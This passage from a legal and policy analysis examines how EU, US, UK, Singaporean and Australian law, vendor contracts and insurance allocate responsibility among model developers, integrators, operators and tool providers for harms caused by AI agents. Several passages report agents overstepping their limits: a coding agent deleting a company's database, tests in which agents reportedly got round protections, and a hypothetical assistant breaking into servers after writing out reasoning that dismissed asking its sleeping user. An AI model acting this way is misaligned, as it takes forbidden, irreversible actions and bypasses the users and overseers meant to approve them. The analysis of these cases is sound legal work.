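The draft could therefore bring many general agents into the high-risk class. But it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Sellers can also respond by describing their products more narrowly. If they do so honestly and design the agent to match, they reduce the risk of misuse in hiring, but the high-risk duties would then not cover the ordinary office work the agent still does.

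Some rules apply to agents outside the high-risk class. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must also design it so that they are told it is AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF, a foundation for agent software, notes that this disclosure rule doesn't apply to an agent that communicates only with other machines. Neither rule covers operational mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

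If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe, Anthropic would have had duties as the provider of the model. Anysphere, which made the coding agent, and PocketOS, which used it, would probably have had no duty under the AI Act to keep powerful keys away from the agent or require approval for deletions. The Act's high-risk rules would not change this in 2027, because ordinary software development is not on the list of high-risk uses.

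The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap by requiring makers of software products sold in the EU to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. Most of these duties are due to apply from December 2027. The law is mainly about protecting products from attack, so it is less clear how far it would help when an agent finds a valid key and misuses it without an attacker's involvement.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

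A firm can take on a provider's duties for a system it did not originally build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended text, this happens in three situations:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

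Suppose a company sells an office agent that reads email, books meetings and drafts documents. The company clearly states in all its materials that customers must not turn the agent into a tool for judging job applicants, and the agent has no features for doing so. An integrator connects the agent to a recruitment database, instructs it to score CVs and reject the lowest-scoring half, and sells the resulting system to a bank.

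The integrator becomes the provider because it has changed the agent's purpose to one on the high-risk list, even though it has not trained a model or altered the seller's code. If it puts the recruitment agent on the market in January 2028, it must carry out the provider's duties, such as checking whether the agent marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The bank would have a deployer's duties, including telling applicants that it uses the agent.

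The seller stops being the provider of that particular system, but it would normally have to help the integrator by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and "failure modes", and giving access for testing. This list, which the Omnibus added to Article 25, addresses the separation of knowledge from control that Reed and colleagues describe.

In this case the seller does not have to help, because it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. That is fair to a seller that never agreed to the use, but it leaves the integrator responsible for an agent whose weaknesses it may not know, and the applicants have no say in the matter.

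Article 25(4) may give the integrator another way to get information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers include firms that provide models, tools and services, so the integrator would need an agreement with the model developer. The requirement also appears to cover the seller of the original agent, which is hard to reconcile with the seller's exemption. If the seller refuses to sign, the integrator would be wise to build on a different agent. No agreement is needed for free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

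Small changes to the example would change who has which duties. If the bank's own staff had repurposed the office agent, the bank could become both provider and deployer. If the integrator had added only a travel-booking feature, the system would not be high-risk and Article 25 would not require a written agreement. If the seller had advertised the agent for recruitment from the start, the seller would already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the integrator would take over that role only by rebranding the agent or substantially modifying it.

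Article 25 resembles the CDM Regulations, which treat a builder who changes a design as a designer. But under those regulations the original architect remains a designer too, whereas Article 25 replaces the old provider with the new one. Article 25 also allows the firms to agree by contract that rebranding will not move the provider's obligations. Under Australia's model safety law, a similar attempt to transfer a duty by contract would be void.

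A different test determines when someone who alters a general-purpose model becomes a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold is about a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would need to take more than 10²⁵. Few integrators train on that scale, but they can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without any training, by giving it new instructions, tools and permissions.

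### American laws on developers and decisions

Recent American laws on AI safety concentrate on the largest model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All companies covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

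New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that prepares for such disasters may also improve its model's behaviour in ordinary jobs. But if a small software company loses its database for a weekend, the harm is far below the threshold, and SB 53 does not require the integrator or the operator to do anything about it.

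The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Several of these six companies build agents as well as models, but the group doesn't include the many smaller firms that build agents on their models.

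State laws on the use of AI mostly concern decisions about people. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 with separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027. From January 2027, California privacy regulations will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money.

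These rules would cover an agent that rejects a loan application without meaningful human involvement, but not normally one that pays the wrong supplier. They protect the person a decision is about, but much of the danger from agents comes from other kinds of actions.

### British regulators and existing law

Britain has no general AI law, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for consumers. DRCF (2026) records that the regulators also wrote to ministers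 in November, setting out what they expect of firms selling these agents.

The CMA had already published guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the CMA reminds these businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does, even if another firm designed or supplied it, and compares this with their responsibility for employees. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the shop cannot defend itself to the CMA by pointing out that an integrator wrote the agent's instructions.

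This rule gives the regulator an obvious firm to approach and the shop a reason to question its supplier. But the rule does not require the integrator to test the agent, and a small shop may have neither the expertise to find the fault nor the bargaining power to make the integrator fix it.

A company that sells its own agent to consumers can owe duties to them directly. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applied to it. Meta must give its users clear information that does not mislead them, and its terms must be fair.

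Financial regulation can also apply to the firm that builds an agent. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under the FCA's rules if their agents arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. An integrator could therefore become subject to those rules by adding one of these features. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in firms the FCA already regulates, obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

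Data protection law comes closer to covering the kind of failure PocketOS suffered. Its two main roles are the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Both must take appropriate steps to protect the data, including against accidental loss. If British law had applied to the rental firms' bookings, the firms would probably have been controllers and PocketOS their processor. PocketOS would then have had to consider who or what could use its keys and how it would restore the data.

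The ICO has also begun asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). It has not found any of these organisations in breach, but the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

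One mistake by an agent can involve several regulators. Suppose a personal agent misreads an email and takes out a loan to buy concert tickets. The ICO might ask how the agent used the email, the FCA how it arranged the loan, and the CMA what the seller had told the customer about the agent's abilities. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that such overlaps expose gaps that sector-based regulation was not designed to handle. It summarises a foresight paper, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which the regulators published to prompt discussion rather than to state policy.

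### Workplace safety law and official guidance

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the Health and Safety at Work Act to AI. It expects an employer to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. If a warehouse uses an agent to direct forklift trucks, the employer must consider what happens when the agent sends a truck down an aisle where someone is working.

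The integrator's position is less certain. Section 6 of the Act places duties on designers and suppliers of articles for use at work, which the Act defines mainly as machinery, equipment and appliances. The maker of a forklift with built-in AI is clearly covered, but a firm that sells only the software may not be. Because the Act concerns people's health and safety, it also offers little help to a business that loses money or data.

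New South Wales addressed workplace AI more directly in a bill its government introduced in November 2025. The bill uses the term "digital work system" for algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. It adds a duty on businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a system allocating work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets or intrusive monitoring. The duty belongs to the business using the system, so a courier company cannot blame its software for assigning too many deliveries.

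Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, make named people accountable for it, add technical controls, and prepare users to work with it. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises organisations to agree on responsibilities with model developers, agent suppliers and tool providers. The framework covers more of the supply chain than most statutes do, but ignoring its advice is not in itself illegal.

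Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States have jointly advised organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Such guidance is voluntary, but a court or regulator may use it to judge what a careful operator would have done.

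### Named duty holders for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies who has legal duties for a machine that makes its own choices. It followed a review by the Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They concluded that it would be wrong to prosecute a person in the driving seat for what a car did while driving itself.

A vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally count as self-driving. It must be able to travel safely and lawfully without anyone watching the road, in the places and conditions the authorisation covers. The safety principles behind this test must be written with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

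Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which may be the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. The entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to do the job. If a software update makes the car worse at recognising cyclists, the entity must deal with the problem, whichever supplier wrote the update.

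Vehicles that carry passengers with nobody ready to drive need a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. For example, if a driverless taxi stops on a level crossing, the operator has to act. The self-driving entity remains responsible for how the vehicle drives.

In other vehicles, a person sits at the controls and can take over. While the car drives itself, this "user-in-charge" cannot be prosecuted for offences caused by how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user still has duties that a person can reasonably perform, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. If the user has to take over, the car must give a clear warning and enough time to respond. The protection ends when that time runs out.

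This arrangement helps keep the user from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The user does not become responsible the instant the software disengages, unlike the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who effectively did. The car must also be able to handle the situation safely if the user fails to respond.

The Act makes it a crime for a self-driving entity or licensed operator to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they need. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without deciding who was to blame.

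The Act shows that legislators can assign responsibility for an autonomous system in advance, but there is no accident record yet to test whether the roles work. In June 2025 the government said it expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless services from spring 2026. Cars are also an easier case than office agents because they all do the same job, on public roads with established rules, and people broadly agree on what good driving looks like. There is no equivalent of a driving test for an agent that can do tasks as different as writing code and negotiating a lease.

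### Who owes what

| Party | Duties specific to AI | General duties that may apply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | EU: document models, and test the most capable. California, and New York and Illinois from 2027: publish safety plans and report major incidents | Data protection | The American laws omit smaller developers and everyday losses |
| Integrator | EU: tell people they are dealing with AI; full provider duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Software security, data protection, financial regulation | A duty to test and limit an ordinary business agent |
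| Operator | EU: oversee high-risk systems from December 2027. Some US states: notify people about automated decisions from 2027 | Consumer, data protection and workplace safety law | A general duty to prevent financial harm to other businesses |
| Tool provider | EU: written agreements when a tool forms part of a high-risk system, unless the tool is free and open-source | Software security, data protection | A duty to make dangerous commands safe for agents |
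| Private user | None under the EU AI Act for personal use | Ordinary civil and criminal law | Little power to check the agent |

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the gaps in legal liability are greatest for model developers. But for safety duties that apply before any harm occurs, the rules are most detailed for large developers and the gap is largest for integrators. For example, California requires large developers to review their catastrophe-prevention plans every year, while a firm that connects a developer's model to a payroll system may have no AI-specific duty to check whether the agent can pay the same person twice.

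Integrators can fall outside these laws for different reasons in different places. The American developer laws apply to firms that train very large models, which most integrators do not. The EU's high-risk duties apply to integrators only for certain uses. British consumer law starts with the business that deals with the consumer, so an integrator that sells only to other businesses may answer to those businesses under contract rather than directly to the regulator.

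An integrator may also avoid the provider's role by building to order. The EU Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions an agent to rank emergency patients could therefore be the provider, and the specialist firm that built it only a supplier. Because ranking emergency patients is on the high-risk list, Article 25 would at least require the hospital to have a written agreement with the firm about the help it will provide. Article 25 would not require such an agreement for an agent that orders bandages.

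## What do contracts for AI agents allocate?

The firms behind an ordinary business agent usually have contracts with each other, even though Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires written agreements only for high-risk AI. These contracts determine who must supervise the agent, what each supplier promises about its product and how much it will pay if the product fails. Most are standard terms that the supplier writes and the customer accepts online. They generally make the customer responsible for what the agent does and limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees.

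### Three model developers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models and, according to Anthropic's index of terms, to business use of its agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's business customers accept a Services Agreement, in force since 1 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026), and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November. Google Cloud's current terms date from 12 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

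| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions and outputs | Customer answers for all activity on its account and must check outputs | Customer answers for agents' actions and must oversee them | Customer must keep agents within Google's use restrictions |
| Warranty | None on quality; sold "as is" | In the May 2025 version, that the service matches its documentation | None, as far as the law allows |
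| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Supplier covers claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer covers claims about | Its inputs and prohibited uses | In the May 2025 version, its own applications, its content and prohibited uses | Its applications, data and prohibited uses, including by agents |

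OpenAI's terms address agents most directly. The customer decides what access and authority to give an agent, and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If the agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the customer is responsible for the purchase and must take up the error with its bank or payment provider. This could put the customer's staff in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over.

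Anthropic caps what a customer can recover and also excludes indirect losses, among which it lists lost profits, lost business and lost data. A company that lost its database through Claude Code might therefore recover less than a year's fees, or nothing.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. By the end of 2023, the major AI companies were offering business customers indemnities against copyright claims, as reported in JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers claims about a model's training data and the content it generates. None of these indemnities would cover a customer's losses if its agent paid the wrong supplier.

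Even the copyright promise suits agents poorly, because an integrator nearly always combines a model with other firms' tools. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its services with technology from elsewhere, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion.

Customers have even less protection when they try beta features. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic offers no indemnity for beta services and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Companies often release new agent features as previews, when the faults in those features are least well known.

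The developers also restrict how customers use agents. Anthropic's usage policy has had a section on agents since September 2025, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. In October 2026 Google extended its restrictions to agents, so customers may not use them for high-risk activities or emergency calls. A customer that breaks these rules must cover resulting claims against Google.

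The terms do less to make firms share safety information. Anthropic's customers must report a compromised account and answer reasonable questions about their compliance with the usage policy. But the commercial terms do not require customers to log what an agent does, nor do they require Anthropic to warn customers about a fault it discovers in a model. Section 6 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires makers of work equipment to warn of serious risks.

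For certain models, Anthropic may keep and review customers' data even if it previously agreed not to keep any. This could preserve evidence of a failure, but the developer would hold it. Anthropic and OpenAI also send disputes with business customers to private arbitration, so courts will seldom publish rulings on how these clauses apply to agents.

### What agent builders pass on

An integrator buys a model under the developer's terms and sells an agent under its own. It can pass the developer's terms on to its customer to avoid promising more than the developer promised it. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that also binds the software firm's customer to Anthropic's commercial terms. IPsoft's *Generative AI Terms*, in effect from 3 December 2024, pass on terms from Google and Anthropic while keeping IPsoft's own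 disclaimers and limits.

Linear sells project-management software that includes AI coding sessions. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) describes terms that apply to existing customers from 11 July 2026. Linear now covers intellectual property claims, while customers cover claims about the material they submit. The liability caps, which used to protect only Linear, now also protect customers.

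OpenAI puts similar responsibility on people who build customised versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. Between the builder and OpenAI, the builder alone is responsible for the GPT's settings and for any output based on them.

A March 2025 study by TermScout, a company that compares contracts, with Stanford's CodeX centre found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% promised that their product would match its documentation. It also found that 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the large model developers' copyright indemnities are more generous than most vendors' terms. The study covered AI vendors in general, so it does not show how often sellers of agents accept responsibility for what the agents do.

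Buyers with enough bargaining power can ask for more. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an American law firm, says businesses can require vendors to cover harm from an agent's unauthorised actions, privacy violations or malfunctions. Vendors may respond by making human supervision a condition of the contract. If the customer then fails to check one of the agent's payments, the vendor can argue that it does not have to cover the harm.

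### Following a $2 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler pays an integrator $120,000 a year for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The integrator pays a model developer $300,000 a year for the model used in all its customers' agents. Both contracts cap liability at the previous twelve months' fees. The agent then pays $2 million on forged invoices, and the bank cannot recover the money.

The wholesaler has to prove that the integrator broke a promise, for example by leaving out an approval step, and that the loss was direct. Even then, the wholesaler recovers only $120,000. The integrator can try to pass that cost to the developer, but a developer that sold its model "as is" may not have made a promise that the integrator can claim it broke.

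| What the firms can prove | Wholesaler bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach, or only an indirect loss | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Breach by the integrator | $1,880,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Breaches by both suppliers | $1,880,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Breaches by both, after the wholesaler has negotiated a $1 million cap | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

These figures leave out legal costs. In the last case, the integrator has promised its customer more than it can recover from its supplier. It could also lose money under the ordinary caps. If one fault in the model caused similar losses for three customers that each paid $120,000 a year, the integrator would owe $360,000 but could recover at most $300,000.

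Passing the developer's terms down to the wholesaler might not give the wholesaler a useful claim against the developer. Anthropic caps its liability based on the fees the customer has paid for its services. The wholesaler has paid only the integrator, so on a literal reading the cap on its claim could be zero.

The caps also weaken the integrator's reason to prevent the loss. If the chance of such a payment is 1% a year, a check that rules it out saves $20,000 in expected losses. But the integrator's expected liability is at most $1,200, so it would spend $5,000 on the check only if customers paid for the check or the integrator feared losing their business.

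Suppliers have reasonable grounds for a liability cap. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model to pay invoices, and it cannot charge each customer for a risk it doesn't know about. The wholesaler knows how much money passes through the account and can set a payment limit. A $50,000 daily limit would have prevented most of this loss. The cap gives the wholesaler a strong reason to set such a limit, but gives the integrator little reason to build one in.

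### People outside the contract

Suppose the $2 million belonged to the wholesaler's clients. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, and only they can enforce it. IMDA points out that third parties therefore cannot usually claim protections the firms have agreed among themselves. The firms' caps also do not limit what a court can award to someone who never accepted them.

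Contracts can still affect such a case indirectly. In Singapore, the contracts surrounding an incident and the parties' bargaining positions can influence whether a court finds that one party owed another a duty of care. Contracts can also determine which firm ultimately pays an award. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement required customers to cover claims related to their own applications, with no cap. Under a contract like that, a developer ordered to pay the clients $2 million could demand the full amount from the integrator. If the integrator had only $500,000, it would be ruined and the developer would have to pay the other $1.5 million.

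Consumers rarely get to negotiate their contracts with the firms that sell them agents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, make users responsible for the actions they direct Claude to take. IMDA's group expected that parties with little bargaining power might accept most of the risk if its allocation were left to the market. This already happens with other products, but agents can cause larger losses and their faults are harder to prove. The group suggested studying simpler ways to settle disputes, legal presumptions in the victim's favour and special liability rules for particular sectors.

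### Why construction law voids some indemnities

Small building firms also have to accept terms written by larger ones. A general contractor might require a roofing firm to cover any claim arising from the roof work, including claims caused by the general contractor's own carelessness. If the general contractor removed a guard rail and a passer-by was hurt, the roofer would have to pay the claim.

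More than 40 American states restrict such clauses through anti-indemnity statutes. Some void only a promise to cover harm that the other party alone caused. Others, including New York's, void the promise for any share of the harm that the other party's negligence caused. If a New York court found the general contractor 70% at fault and the roofer 30%, the general contractor could not use the contract to recover its 70% share from the roofer.

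Legislators acted mainly because subcontractors often had to accept the clause or lose the job, and because a general contractor that could pass on the cost of its own carelessness had less reason to prevent accidents. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on the second reason in *Davis v Commonwealth Edison* (1975), when it upheld the state's law as a way to preserve the incentive for those in charge of building work to make it safe.

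The statutes have some loopholes. In several states, a general contractor can still require the roofer to buy insurance that covers both of them, which may pass the cost on to the roofer through the premium. Texas also restricts these insurance requirements, but it still lets a firm promise to cover injuries to its own employees, who are among those most likely to be hurt.

No American state has a comparable statute aimed at AI suppliers. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer covers third-party claims related to its inputs, except to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. These exceptions do not include negligence. Since an agent acts on its inputs, Anthropic could argue that a customer must cover a claim that Anthropic's careless training helped to cause. The customer would have a good counterargument under California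 law, which governs most of these contracts, because courts there usually require explicit wording before making one party pay for another's active negligence.

An anti-indemnity statute would not have helped the wholesaler, because it stops a firm from passing its liability to someone else, and the wholesaler's problem was the cap on what it could recover. General contract law places some limits on caps. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but few failures by agents are likely to count as wilful.

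Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. But Anthropic's contracts with British businesses are under Irish law, which may take them outside the Act.

Australian law protects small businesses from unfair standard terms, and in November 2023 Google Cloud changed five sections of its terms to comply. This suggests that a statute can change even a very large supplier's contract. Australia's ban on contracting out of workplace safety duties is stricter, but it does not cover purely financial losses.

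### The Shared Responsibility Framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that includes several large model developers and cloud companies. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, is meant to give every part of an AI system one accountable party.

The idea comes from cloud computing. A company that rents a bare server must install and update the software on it, while the cloud provider maintains the building and the hardware. If the company rents a finished email service, the provider handles the software too, but the company still decides who gets an account. Cloud providers publish charts of these divisions so that customers know which security tasks remain theirs.

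CoSAI extends this approach to five layers: the business using the system, its information, the application, the platform and the model's supply chain. It illustrates them with a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data.

- The model provider is accountable for how easily the model falls for such tricks and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider must keep one customer's systems separate from another's, to contain the damage.
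- The application developer should have checked inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The organisation using the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared for incidents.

This is useful for investigating a failure because each firm has to explain its own precautions. The organisation using the system is also supposed to assign accountability across all layers, which resembles the client's role under the CDM Regulations. The framework includes a one-year plan for putting this into practice and examples of the evidence a customer should request from suppliers.

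The rule of one accountable party becomes harder to apply to agents. CoSAI's framework gives primary responsibility for controls on tool use to the provider of the agent's underlying software, and a supporting responsibility to the application developer. In the PocketOS case, Anysphere seems to have held both roles. Railway, whose command deleted the database without a delay, does not clearly fit any of the framework's eight categories, because none covers providers of outside tools. A chart that assigns every responsibility in the framework could therefore still omit one of the most effective precautions.

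The framework has no legal force of its own, and CoSAI describes it as a complement to existing rules and standards. A customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract, and a court might treat it as evidence of good practice. But a supplier could accept every task the framework assigns it and still cap its liability at a year's fees.

### What insurers will cover

The wholesaler could try to insure the loss that its suppliers will not pay for. Many business policies don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders can dispute whether they cover losses it causes. Insurers have begun to exclude such losses explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability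 policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy would probably not cover losses from the forged invoices. These policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, and the standard American wording does not count electronic data as physical property. A cyber policy may require a security breach, and there may not have been one, because the AI agent had permission to make payments. A crime policy may cover a fraud that deceives an employee, but the insurer could argue that deceiving an AI agent is different.

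Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would not necessarily cover a system that performed as expected but made one very expensive mistake. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded to insure agents, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent testing.

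An insurer that tests an agent before covering it can give the integrator a reason to add safeguards, which the liability cap does not do. If a $5,000 safeguard that checks payments reduced the premium by $8,000, the integrator would save $3,000 by installing it. But the insurer needs records of past losses to set such a discount accurately, and agents are too new to have many.

Shared models also make agent failures harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $2 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims totalling $20 million, and premiums of $25,000 per firm would cover them. If all the firms use the same model and one faulty update affects every agent, the claims could reach $2 billion. The insurer can cap its total payout for any single fault, but the insured firms would then bear the losses above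 the cap.

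## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

A third party harmed by an agent has no contract to sue under, so they need a rule of general law that makes one of the firms behind the agent pay. This matters particularly in the United States. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Experts told the press that American law may not cover agents that go rogue, and Congress is drafting bills.

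### Three routes to compensation

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable type. Any firm in the supply chain can be liable, but only if the injured person can show what that firm did wrong.

Product liability, a form of strict liability, requires the maker of a defective product to pay for harm even if the maker was careful. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

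The law also makes some people pay for wrongs that others commit on their behalf, which is called vicarious liability. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over at work, the employer normally has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. A court that treated an AI agent like the driver would make the operator pay.

| Route | Who is most likely to pay | Main obstacle with agents |
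|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Operator or integrator | Proving who was careless, and how |
| Product liability | Integrator, and sometimes the model developer | Software may not count as a product, and financial losses often don't count as damage |
| Vicarious liability | Operator | An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong |

### Alice's assistant in a negligence claim

IMDA's working group applied the law to a hypothetical case. A user named Alice has a personal assistant agent, which breaks into a cloud company's servers to fetch her details and book a class. The cloud company loses business, and some of its other customers suffer identity theft.

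The claimants would have to establish a duty of care. The group agreed that every firm could foresee that its carelessness might hurt strangers, so the difficulty would be meeting Singapore's requirement of a close relationship between the firm and the claimants. If Company Y, which built the assistant, owed a duty to everyone with files on any server the agent might reach, it would owe a duty to almost the whole world. One possible reply was that firms sell these products for use at scale and often have to fix security holes in them, which brings the firms closer to the people they may harm. The group did not settle the limits of such a duty.

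If there is a duty, a court would ask whether each party took reasonable care over what it controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow users' instructions and refuse illegal acts. It could also have told Company Y about remaining weaknesses, including how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Some members thought a developer should deal only with general risks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others expected more of the party with the most control over the model. Breaking into servers is illegal whatever job an agent is doing, so even under the narrower view, claimants could argue that the developer should have guarded against it.

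The tool provider supplied browser software that carried out the model's clicks. The provider might still be at fault if the agent broke in through a website that had a known record of harm and that the tool could have blocked.

Company Y could have tested whether the assistant followed instructions and added safeguards if the results were poor. Its terms warned that the agent might act unexpectedly and made users responsible for whatever it did. A warning can help show reasonable care, but the group worried that every firm might disclaim responsibility and leave the user with all the risk. The cloud company's customers never saw the warning, so it is a weaker defense against their claim than against one from Alice.

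The group proposed holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Company Y sells the assistant to the general public. She had repeated her instruction to ask first each time she gave the agent a new task. She could also have watched it work, but doing so constantly would be a heavy burden. Before breaking in, the agent wrote out reasoning that mentioned consulting Alice but dismissed the idea because she was asleep and the class might fill up. If that text is accurate, a better instruction would have made no difference, but a court could not simply rely on a model's account of its own reasoning.

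The cloud company is a claimant, but the customers whose files leaked might sue it too. Those customers controlled only where they stored their files. IMDA's example assumes that the company's security met the industry standard. If it hadn't, a court could reduce the company's compensation for contributory negligence, meaning carelessness that added to its own loss. The group also wondered whether such companies should take precautions specifically against agents, such as tests that only humans can pass.

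### The British statement on AI harms

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, wrote the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

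The taskforce concluded that negligence law can deal with AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrowly targeted applications are also likely to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Company Y falls between these categories because it sells a finished application that can do almost anything. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the taskforce also thought software updates could support imposing a duty of care on an application's developer. That would strengthen the argument about fixing security holes.

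English law may also make causation easier to prove when several firms contribute to one loss. Suppose a weak model and a missing approval step together lead an agent to pay a forged invoice, and nobody can show that either fault was necessary for the loss or enough to cause it alone. The claimant may need to prove only that each fault "materially contributed" to the loss. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI.

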